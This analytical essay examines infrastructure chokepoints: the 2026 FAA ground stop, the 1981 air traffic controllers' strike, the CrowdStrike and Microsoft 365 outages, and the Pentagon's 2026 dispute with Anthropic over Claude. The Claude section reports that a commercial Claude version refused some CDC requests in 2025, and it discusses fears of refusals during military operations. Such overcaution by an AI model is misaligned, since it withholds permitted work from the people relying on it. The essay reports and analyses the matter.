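FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, described the sequence of events to Congress on 1 December. A technician tried to install the device on 21 October and failed. He tried again on 13 November without realising that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line.

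Bedford and L3Harris still disagree about blame. Bedford cited a bad installation, while L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that the recent change to fibre had made the problem worse. Both could be right, and Bedford's analysis was only preliminary.

L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

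The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, but said the stop had not caused them all. Reuters' *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026) puts the eventual total at more than 18,000, with over 1.5 million passengers affected. Many planes and crews had ended up in the wrong place. By early evening 827 flights had diverted, 670 of them back to their departure airports, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. Airlines cancelled more than 6,600 of Saturday's 41,000 flights, but by Sunday the cancellation rate had fallen to about 5%, compared with the usual 3.4% (WSVN, *What to know about flights after the US nationwide ground stop*).

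### Planes on the ground can wait

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began. Their tolerance time was very short, and at most as long as their fuel would last. A plane at the gate could wait much longer. The FAA reduced the number of aircraft in the air to almost none within a few hours by halting departures, but a grid operator has no comparable way to protect a patient on a ventilator.

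Controllers could get the 3,500 aircraft down safely because some radio frequencies and radar feeds worked throughout the network failure. Life-saving, police and military flights continued.

The four hours also make air traffic control look more fragile than it is. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026), Duffy told FAA staff to do what they needed to if they weren't completely sure that flying was safe. Stopping everything is a sensible response to a fault that engineers may fix by evening. If the repair had needed weeks, the FAA would probably have spaced planes further apart and run as many flights as the working equipment allowed.

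The target of a threat would also have learned from the ground stop that a stoppage can make people more willing to pay. Duffy raised his request for modernisation money from $30 billion to $50 billion and told senators that further outages were very possible unless they acted. (This was a warning rather than a threat, since he would not have caused the outages.) But members of both parties asked for an itemised account before they would pay, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

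### The strike of 1981

Members of the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) walked out on the morning of 3 August 1981. Their best-known demand was a $10,000 pay rise. Federal law forbade government employees to strike, and President Ronald Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Traffic Controllers Strike*, broadcast that evening, said that those who stayed out faced dismissal, stiff civil penalties and possibly criminal charges.

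That night the union claimed that 85% of its members were out, while the FAA said closer to 70%. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the system in August and September, counted about 11,400 strikers in a workforce of 17,272, or 66% (NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*). Other accounts give 12,000 or 13,000, perhaps because they include strikers who went back before the deadline. On 5 August the government dismissed the 11,345 who had not returned, according to h2g2's *The 1981 US Air Traffic Controllers Strike*, an entry in a reader-written encyclopedia.

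The loss of skill was greater than the loss of numbers. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that 13,200 controllers were fully qualified before the strike and only about 3,400 afterwards.

The government had a plan ready. It staffed the towers and radar rooms with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 non-striking controllers and 900 military controllers, according to *More Than a Labor Dispute*, a history of the strike. Together they numbered about 5,900, roughly a third the size of the old workforce.

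Figures for the first days are rough. According to the Wikipedia article *1981 Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization strike*, the walkout had stopped 70% of flights later on the first day, while according to h2g2, about half of scheduled flights took off over the first 48 hours. The Safety Board's firmer figures put the system's capacity after the strike at between 75% and 83% of the airlines' earlier schedules.

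### How a third of the staff handled three-quarters of the flights

Long hours are part of the answer. According to h2g2, people who had worked 40 hours a week were ready to work 60. At that rate, 5,900 of them could do the work of about 8,850, or half the old workforce.

Much of the rest came from flow control, which means holding planes at their departure airports until there is room further along the route. A radar room needs enough controllers for its busiest hour, so a smaller staff can handle nearly as many flights if they arrive evenly. The FAA also decided which flights should go first. According to h2g2, PATCO had previously asked for some of the FAA's methods without success.

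The share formula shows how close the strikers came. By headcount they controlled 66% of the function. To get from the remaining 34% up to 75% of normal traffic, everyone else had to expand by about 120%, which is far more than most of the invented bakers and taxi drivers could manage. With that much expansion available, the share needed for a chokepoint depends on how many flights the country has to have:

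| Minimum service | Share the strikers needed | Did 66% exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of normal flights | 61% | Yes |
| 75% | 66% | About level |
| 50% | 77% | No |

(Headcount is a crude measure of control, and the expansion took time, so the table is only a rough guide.)

PATCO would thus have held a chokepoint in a country that could not do without 85% of its flights. Whether the United States could do without them was partly for its government to decide. About 60% of the 800,000 people who flew each day were on business trips, and many of them could telephone, drive or take a train instead. Airlines also carried blood supplies and the paper that banks needed to transfer funds, but the remaining flights could carry these. The minimum service for electricity is much harder to lower, because a sewage pump with half the power it needs may not pump at all.

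### Why the government refused to settle

The government could have afforded the $10,000 rise, which would have cost about $173 million a year for all 17,272 controllers. Air transport then brought in about $30 billion a year, so losing a quarter of that revenue would have cost the industry as much in little more than a week. This comparison leaves out PATCO's other demands, and lost revenue overstates the economic loss, but it is hard to explain the government's refusal by the cost of this one settlement.

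The government was also thinking about its other employees. Jetwhine (2026), an aviation blog, quotes an article its author wrote at the time, which argued that a PATCO victory would cripple the administration's control over its workforce because staff at other agencies would soon want a similar package. On this view, conceding would have cost far more than $173 million, so the government had reason to refuse even if the strike hurt it badly.

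The government could also retaliate against the controllers. It had the law on its side and expected public support, since controllers were already well paid. Because it was running a partial service, it could dismiss the strikers without stopping air traffic. The power workers whose strike succeeded in Northern Ireland in 1974 faced no such threat of replacement.

The dismissals frightened people and also took away the strikers' leverage. Strikers put pressure on an employer by offering to return to work, and after 5 August the government no longer wanted these strikers back. Drew Lewis, the transportation secretary, declared the strike over "to all intents and purposes" while some 11,000 controllers were still out. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower*, which quotes him, reports that 1,763 people in New York City applied for the vacant jobs in the first five hours.

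### The price of winning

Applicants still had to be trained, however. The FAA planned to triple its intake of trainees from 1,800 a year, but by September 1985, four years after the strike, it had only about 8,300 fully qualified controllers, 63% of the pre-strike number. The GAO found that staffing had nearly recovered at four airports in northern New Jersey, but the regional centre in New York still had 48% fewer controllers than before the strike.

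Trainees filled many of the gaps. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) reports that 66% of controllers were fully qualified, below the FAA's target of 75%. The Flight Safety Foundation concluded that the system in 1985 was "not unsafe" but offered less safety than before the strike, according to GAO's *Problems Facing the Air Traffic Control Work Force*.

Most of this resulted from the punishment rather than the strike. The strikers knew the airspace and could have returned to work within days if the government had taken them back. It chose instead to spend years training replacements, and that choice became harder to reverse over time. When the GAO surveyed the workforce for *FAA Staffing* (1986), 60% of controllers and 85% of facility managers opposed rehiring any of the strikers, partly because they thought it would hurt morale.

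In the 1981 strike, substitutes could handle half the flights within a couple of days and three-quarters probably within a few weeks at most, but restoring a full staff of qualified controllers took more than four years. A coercer who considered only the time needed to restore full staffing would have greatly overestimated its leverage.

### Would the fallback still work?

The American government shutdown of 2025 provides some evidence. Controllers went unpaid from 1 October to 12 November, and growing numbers called in sick. Duffy said that short staffing, which normally accounts for about 5% of flight delays, was accounting for 53% (quoted in Fox Business, *FAA*). An emergency order from the FAA (2025), effective 7 November, provided for 10% flight cuts at listed airports. As attendance improved, the FAA (2025) lowered the cuts then in force at 40 airports from 6% to 3%.

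In 1981 the FAA lost two-thirds of its controllers, and flights fell by a quarter. In 2025 it had to cut flights after losing what must have been a much smaller share of its staff. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in 1981 the FAA was using every supervisor it could find to break a strike, while in 2025 it was trying to avoid risk during a budget dispute. But the system seems to have less spare capacity now. Duffy said many controllers were already working extended shifts, so a 60-hour week would add less than it once did. Traffic has also grown, from about 14,000 commercial flights a day in 1981 to more than 26,000 scheduled for the Sunday after the ground stop.

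The reserve of replacement staff is harder to judge. Time put the pool of military controllers in 1981 at 10,000, but the FAA used fewer than a tenth of them. Controllers qualify for a particular area of airspace and must learn its routes before working alone, which probably limited the Army and Air Force's contribution more than their numbers did. Supervisors mattered more because they already worked at the facilities. A government that wanted to know whether it could repeat 1981 should therefore count the supervisors who could take over a radar position immediately. I suspect it could still run a reduced service, but with fewer flights than in 1981 and for less time before the staff were exhausted.

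(The shutdown ended five days after the cuts took effect. Absent controllers may have helped to end it, although they had made no joint demand and Congress was under plenty of other pressure.)

None of these people would help much if the coercer controlled the network. The stand-ins in 1981 had working radar screens. In November 2026 the controllers were at their posts, but the signals were unreliable, and at times the problem affected both the main and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). Twenty-two centres had separate staff but depended on one network run by one contractor.

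That contractor was trying to help, and L3Harris blocked the traffic from the two sites. If a network operator refused to help, the FAA could perhaps seize the equipment and hire the technicians. It could not switch to another network because, as Bedford told Congress, the replacement was running late. Punishing the operator would also be harder than punishing PATCO, at least until somebody else learned to run the system.

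AI has a small part in air traffic control so far. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that the FAA has begun to introduce SMART, an AI-enhanced tool for managing routes, and that its maker denied any connection with the ground stop. Controllers can do without advice on routes on an ordinary day. But in 1981 the FAA stretched a third of its staff so far by managing traffic centrally, and if it comes to rely on SMART for that job, it will need another way to do it when SMART stops working.

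## Widely used software that failed: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Microsoft 365 in 2026

A day-long outage of Microsoft 365, the office software that includes Outlook email and the meeting app Teams, ended about four hours before the ground stop of 13 November 2026 began. Microsoft 365 had more than 450 million paid subscriptions, according to WHDH's *Microsoft reports progress as it works to recover email and other services*. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, yet it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and shops. The Microsoft outage was not far worse, which suggests that market share is a poor measure of leverage. Nobody made a demand in either case, so the comparison is mainly about how much harm a provider can do by stopping.

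### A day without email

KSL says the Microsoft outage began on 11 November, but Microsoft recorded it as lasting from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Time zones can't explain the difference, because at 16:20 UTC it was already the 12th or later everywhere. The earlier date may refer to a change in traffic on the evening of the 11th in America, which helped cause the failure but happened while email was still working.

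Downdetector, a website that counts users' complaints about faults, recorded unusually many in 74 countries and territories within about an hour. According to the post that Enikos' *Microsoft* (2026) reproduces, a country counted once complaints reached ten times their normal level, with at least 20 in five minutes. Because that threshold was low, the figure shows roughly how far the outage spread but not how severe it was.

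Microsoft traced the failure to its gateway, the servers that receive users' connections and pass them to the right service. In July it had begun updating these servers with a fix that contained a hidden defect. Under certain loads, the defect made a server's processor cores queue for the same internal resource until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on servers with more cores, but Microsoft had tested the fix mainly on weaker machines with fewer. The defect caused no problems for more than three months.

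Then two fairly ordinary events coincided. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the company's incident report, an automated system moved Teams traffic at 01:07 UTC on 12 November to the gateway that also handled Outlook's email service, Exchange Online. About 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Some 15 hours later, as American traffic peaked, servers began to freeze.

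When a server froze, Microsoft's systems sent its users to servers that were still working. This is normally the right response, but those servers had the same defect and now had more work. If 14% of servers are missing, each remaining server has to carry 16% more than usual, and if half are missing, twice as much. More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive in less than two hours, according to a post by the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna quoted in Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*. El Cronista applies the 80% to North America only. Barriers between parts of the gateway should have contained the failure, but a separate fault kept them from working.

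This makes g negative in the share formula, where g is the fraction by which other providers can expand. If society needs 85% of normal service and the other providers can't expand, a provider needs a 15% share to occupy a chokepoint. If the others lose a tenth of their own capacity when the extra load arrives, a 6% share is enough.

Microsoft also had a second gateway of a different design, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Teams and the file-storage services could move to it, so they recovered earlier than Exchange Online, which could not. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Microsoft's engineers restored some services much sooner than others largely because those services had a substitute without the defect.

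Repairing the original gateway was slow because servers that came back online faced a queue of waiting users and froze again. Microsoft's usual rollback tools also couldn't quickly undo a change that was several months old. Engineers had to take servers out of service in groups, restart them, install a correction, restart them again and put them back. Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365大規模障害、なぜ復旧に時間がかかった？* (2026) adds that they limited traffic and checked that each stage was stable before continuing. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to divide the gateway into smaller zones, so that a failure in one is less likely to spread.

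### Telephones, paper and WhatsApp

Most people found another way to communicate. The Japanese government arranged to use telephones, and hospitals in England switched to other computer systems or paper records, according to Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*. British schools asked parents to phone instead of email. One office worker quoted in WOKV's *The Latest* had moved meetings to WhatsApp.

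Transport mostly kept running. Air India and IndiGo had trouble with customers' emails but kept flying, and UA.News' *Microsoft outage affects NHS and UK police* reports normal operations at Heathrow, Manchester and Stansted airports. Germany's federal office for information security said the outage was not hindering federal authorities, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Microsoft-Panne* (2026). Norwegian ministries and Singapore's government lost email.

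Email also tolerates delay. A mail server that can't deliver a message can keep it and try again later. Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours and found no business messages that were permanently lost.

But some functions did stop. New Zealand's immigration service suspended all visa processing, according to UNIAN's *Глобальний збій Microsoft порушив роботу офісів, шкіл і держслужб по всьому світу*. A judge in Manchester halted a trial and sent the jurors home. In Worcestershire, people could not use the county council's online portals for adults' and children's social care, because logging in required an email that never arrived. The council gave out telephone numbers for urgent cases instead, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026). Child protection's dependence on Outlook would have been easy to overlook in a list of the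 systems it needs.

Reports of how the Microsoft 365 outage affected hospitals are mixed. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations and that the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including some for cancer. A British union said that staff taking emergency calls couldn't pass on patients' details in the normal way, though life-threatening calls seemed unaffected. In Toronto, the Unity Health network declared a "code grey", meaning an infrastructure failure, but said that patient care had not suffered, according to HeadTopics' *Toronto hospitals and services recover email access after global Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

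### Why CrowdStrike's update needed repair by hand

CrowdStrike's software watches computers for signs of an attack. To do so it runs partly in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file of new detection rules that triggered such an error. Computers that received it crashed, restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again.

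CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Someone had to start each one in a restricted mode, delete the file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed that machine's recovery key. The repair takes a few minutes per computer, which adds up to a very long job for an airline with thousands of computers in dozens of airports.

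The update hit nearly 8.5 million devices, according to Dunya News' *Microsoft says productivity software suite recovering after outage*. The US Congressional Research Service estimated that this was less than 1% of Windows machines, according to Business Standard. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had $5.4 billion in direct losses, excluding Microsoft. Healthcare and banking lost the most.

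Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million. Other American airlines had the same computer crashes but recovered sooner. Delta's system for matching crews to flights could not catch up with the changes, so planes stayed grounded even after technicians had repaired many of the computers. The substitution time therefore depended on the airline as well as on CrowdStrike.

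### A small share of what?

The two outages suggest that a provider's importance has little to do with its number of users. Microsoft's outage affected a huge number of people, but most of them could telephone instead. Relatively few machines were affected by CrowdStrike's, but they did jobs such as checking in passengers and could not be readily replaced.

The estimated losses partly support this. The Anderson Economic Group put the cost of the Microsoft outage at about $7 billion, as IBTimes Australia reports, which is roughly $16 for each paid subscription. Parametrix's figure for CrowdStrike comes to about $635 for each crashed computer, or forty times as much, even though it covers only one group of companies. (The ratio is crude, since nobody has published how many subscribers lost their email.)

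But the estimated *total* for Microsoft is larger than Parametrix's total for CrowdStrike. The two estimates have different scopes, and some rough estimates of worldwide damage from CrowdStrike are $10 billion or more. These figures are too uncertain to show which outage cost more, but they do show that Microsoft's was not harmless.

The "less than 1%" figure is also misleading because it counts all Windows computers, most of which belong to households and small firms that would never buy CrowdStrike's software. More than half of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers. For air travel, the relevant figure is the share of check-in that depended on CrowdStrike, which was close to 100% at an airline that used it on every desk. The CrowdStrike failure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a provider with a tiny share can do great harm, and better evidence that regulators need to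 measure a provider's share of a function rather than its share of a software market.

The functions CrowdStrike stopped did have some spares, since airlines keep extra computers and hospitals keep backup servers. But a spare that ran the same security software could receive the same update and crash too. Microsoft's gateway was vulnerable in the same way, because its many servers shared a defect. As with the Spanish solar farms, counting the machines would not have revealed this.

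Leverage also depends on who can end the stoppage. Once CrowdStrike's customers knew which file to delete, they could do the repairs themselves, and CrowdStrike could not have stopped them. Microsoft's customers had to wait for Microsoft, and could not have opened their mailboxes if the company had wanted to keep them closed. A deliberate stoppage of email could therefore last much longer than one caused by a bad security update, although it would do less harm in the first few hours.

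One day is also too short to measure the tolerance time for email. People can telephone each other for a day without much trouble. After a month they might badly need the contracts and addresses in their old messages, and New Zealand's immigration service would have a month of visa applications waiting. Tolerance also weakened over time in Ireland in 1970, when shopkeepers accepted cheques for months but were less sure about them by the autumn.

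### Did the failures of November 2026 have a common cause?

The Microsoft outage, the ground stop and the JPMorgan fault happened within five days, and Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA) also had failures on 17 November. If these failures had shared a hidden cause, organisations with separate staff and suppliers would have failed as if they were a single provider.

Officials and companies denied any link. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of one, KSL reports. On 13 November, Microsoft said that its outage was not related to a cyberattack or to AI agents, according to WSVN's *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage*. Microsoft also ruled out AI tools as a cause in its later incident report. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, Apple blamed an internal update, and the NSA blamed routine maintenance.

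Outside experts were less satisfied. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency, such as AI. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also said the failures were no coincidence. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent very unlikely but would not rule it out. Marcus Rogers of Purdue asked how companies could be sure there had been no cyberattack when they also said they didn't know the cause.

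Marlin's argument depends on how often large organisations have failures like these in an ordinary week, and he gives no figure. Suppose, for illustration, that the failures are independent and that an average of one a week is big enough to make the news. The chance that a year includes at least one week with six or more is then about 3%. If the average is two a week, the chance is about 58%. Reporters also look harder for outages after a big one, which makes a cluster look denser than it is.

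Rogers's question is a fair objection to Microsoft's early denials, which came while engineers were still restoring the service. The later explanation is more convincing because it accounts for details such as why restarted servers froze again and why Teams recovered before email. No AI agent is needed to explain any of this. But the explanation is Microsoft's account of its own failure, and the company had an obvious interest in denying an attack.

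Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Senator Mark Warner suggested a different kind of common cause for failures. They said AI tools are finding security flaws so fast that organisations have to patch many systems at once, and hurried patches can break things. Clayton told Fox News that this had happened at the NSA, where some systems did not come back up after being patched following an October alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

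The theory fits the NSA but not the larger failures. Microsoft's defect dates from July, months before the PHP alert, and the FAA was changing its router because a telecom company was retiring a copper line. Microsoft hasn't said what its July fix was for, so an earlier security flaw could have prompted it. The available evidence best supports the explanation in CityNews' column *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026), which treats these as separate failures of systems with similar weaknesses, such as hidden bugs and safeguards that don't contain a fault.

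Rogers worried that if a tiny human error can bring down systems like these, a targeted attack could do so more easily. An outside attacker would still have had to find a defect that Microsoft itself had missed for three months, which a provider withholding its own service would not need to do.

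## The Pentagon's dependence on Claude in 2026

In January 2026, senior Pentagon officials began to worry that Anthropic might withhold its AI model, Claude. The US military had come to rely on Claude to process intelligence on its classified networks and had no comparable alternative there. Anthropic and the Pentagon were also arguing about what the military could use Claude for. In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude. The dispute was between a company and its customer, and nobody suggested that Claude was pursuing aims of its own.

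### Why the military had only one frontier model

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of two lawsuits over the dispute. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. In July 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but in February 2026 the military was still not using the other three companies' models for classified work.

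Two reports from that February disagree about what alternatives the military had. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* calls Claude the only AI model available in the military's classified systems. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* counts two large generative models there, but says only Claude was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. By either account, the military had no comparable model in place. The difference matters a little because a weaker model might have managed some of the simpler summaries if Claude had become unavailable.

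Anthropic's rivals had good models but had not connected them to the classified networks. A defence official told Defense One that Claude was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud service. In a podcast interview quoted in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave as one commercial reason that the other companies had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work alongside customers. Change Healthcare's competitors likewise lacked the connections to take over its customers in 2024.

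Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and it could not fire weapons. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places. One was the Maven Smart System, a platform run by Palantir. Analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then gave the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, a BBC report in Prensa Libre.

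It is hard to tell what share of intelligence analysis depended on Claude, since people still did much of the work. The Pentagon didn't know either, and in February it was reportedly asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products.

### Two accounts of the dispute

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for military staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both had been in its terms for the military from the start.

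Michael says the dispute became urgent after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in early January. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude, and both Palantir and the Pentagon took the question as a possible threat to their access. Michael wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused an instruction during the next raid. He told Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, and he recalls a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders saw how much they depended on one supplier.

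The Pentagon presents its demand as a matter of principle. It said in a statement that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by limiting lawful uses of technology that troops depend on (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two limits. An officer in the middle of an operation might reasonably object to having to make that call.

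Anthropic describes its question to Palantir as routine. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a spokesperson said the company's talks with the Pentagon had been about the two limits, not current operations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do for surveillance. In his view, the two limits covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions.

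These accounts are more compatible than the dispute between the people giving them suggests. A supplier's routine question can alarm a customer with no other supplier. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to the use its executive had asked about.

### Who threatened whom

The explicit threats came from the government. In mid-February a senior official told Axios that the Pentagon was close to cutting ties with Anthropic and would "make sure they pay a price". On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems, and bar it from working with the Pentagon's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production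 Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that one threat implied his company was a danger to national security, while the other implied its product was essential to it. The two threats conflict less than they seem to, since a customer can badly need something from a supplier it doesn't trust. But an email sent on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, casts doubt on how far the distrust went. Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here".

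At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened major civil and criminal consequences if the company was not helpful in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

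The undisputed facts that Lin sets out do not show Anthropic threatening to cut off its service. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. After the designation, he said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat operations. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and Hegseth said it wanted a veto over operations. But Anthropic refused only to permit two further uses, and it remained willing to supply Claude for the rest.

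A refusal can still be coercive if the customer can't do without what the supplier refuses, as with Hayek's spring in the oasis. But the Pentagon did not claim to need the two uses at issue, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its spokesman Sean Parnell called the idea that it wanted them a false narrative. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limit at all. That objection is serious, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic was threatening anyone.

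The Pentagon's own conduct fits the definition of coercion much better, because it combined a demand with a deadline and a threat of harm. The Pentagon didn't get what it demanded. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic little, since its $200 million value was under 2% of the company's $14 billion annual revenue. The designation was far more dangerous, and Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 if the designation stood. But the company could challenge it in court, and maintained that dropping the limits would undermine its founding purpose.

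### Could Anthropic have turned Claude off?

In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could do neither, and the government offered nothing to rebut that evidence. After Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access or change the model or see what users ask it. A deployed model also doesn't change on its own. To alter it, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the usage limits.

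Anthropic was therefore more like a firm that had sold the Pentagon a generator than a power company. It could have withheld support and newer models, but it could not have immediately shut off the Claude models the Pentagon already had. A customer who reaches a model through the developer's servers is in a much weaker position, because the developer can cut off access at any time.

The Pentagon faced two more plausible dangers. One was that Claude would refuse a task because of how Anthropic had trained it. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this and there was no sign of malice. The other was that Anthropic would stop supplying new models while its rivals' models improved. This would have hurt the military gradually, leaving it months to find a replacement.

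### Opposite rulings under two laws

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, but she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and she made the injunction permanent. The law before her concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one.

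The federal appeals court in Washington instead upheld Anthropic's exclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", so the court did not require hostile intent. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model.

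The majority also relied on the refusals at a federal agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break Claude's terms of use (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). It found it reasonable to fear a refusal during active operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

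Lin thought the government was punishing speech, while the appeals court thought it was responding to a failed negotiation. But neither ruling depends on Anthropic having threatened to withhold Claude. In the appeals court's view, a supplier's *ability* to limit something the military needs can justify excluding that supplier. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries that this reasoning could apply to a cloud company that says it will stop service if the government doesn't pay its bills.

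On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Until one of the rulings changes, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

### Hours to sign, months to switch

Before the phase-out began, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military might need three months or longer to regain a comparably powerful tool on its classified networks, and a year or more to fully replace the capability. A Pentagon official expected more frontier models on GenAI.mil before summer, but that platform serves unclassified work.

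The table shows how long the switch took. The March entry comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the June entry from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), and the September entry from Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Time since Trump's order | Progress |
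|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hours | OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks |
| 17 March | 18 days | The Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month to *start* the switch |
| 8 June | Over 3 months | The Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| 10 September | About 6½ months | Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved |
| 5 October | Just over 7 months | The Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products |

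xAI had joined OpenAI on the classified side by early March, and the Pentagon later signed a contract with Google too.

The main uncertainty is about Maven. Michael said in September that all of its work had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude the week before its October statement, including in operations against Iran, and some said intelligence staff had used it through Maven. Michael had reason to make the change sound easy, and the BBC's sources included former officials and outside contractors, who may not have known how much work had moved. Perhaps Maven's main tasks moved over the summer while some staff kept using Claude.

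On this evidence, the substitution time for most of the work was probably three to six months. The full seven months is too high because it includes removing the last few uses. The Pentagon also still had Claude while it looked for alternatives. If Claude had suddenly stopped, the Pentagon might have replaced it faster by skipping some reviews, but it would then have had a less thoroughly tested model in the middle of a war.

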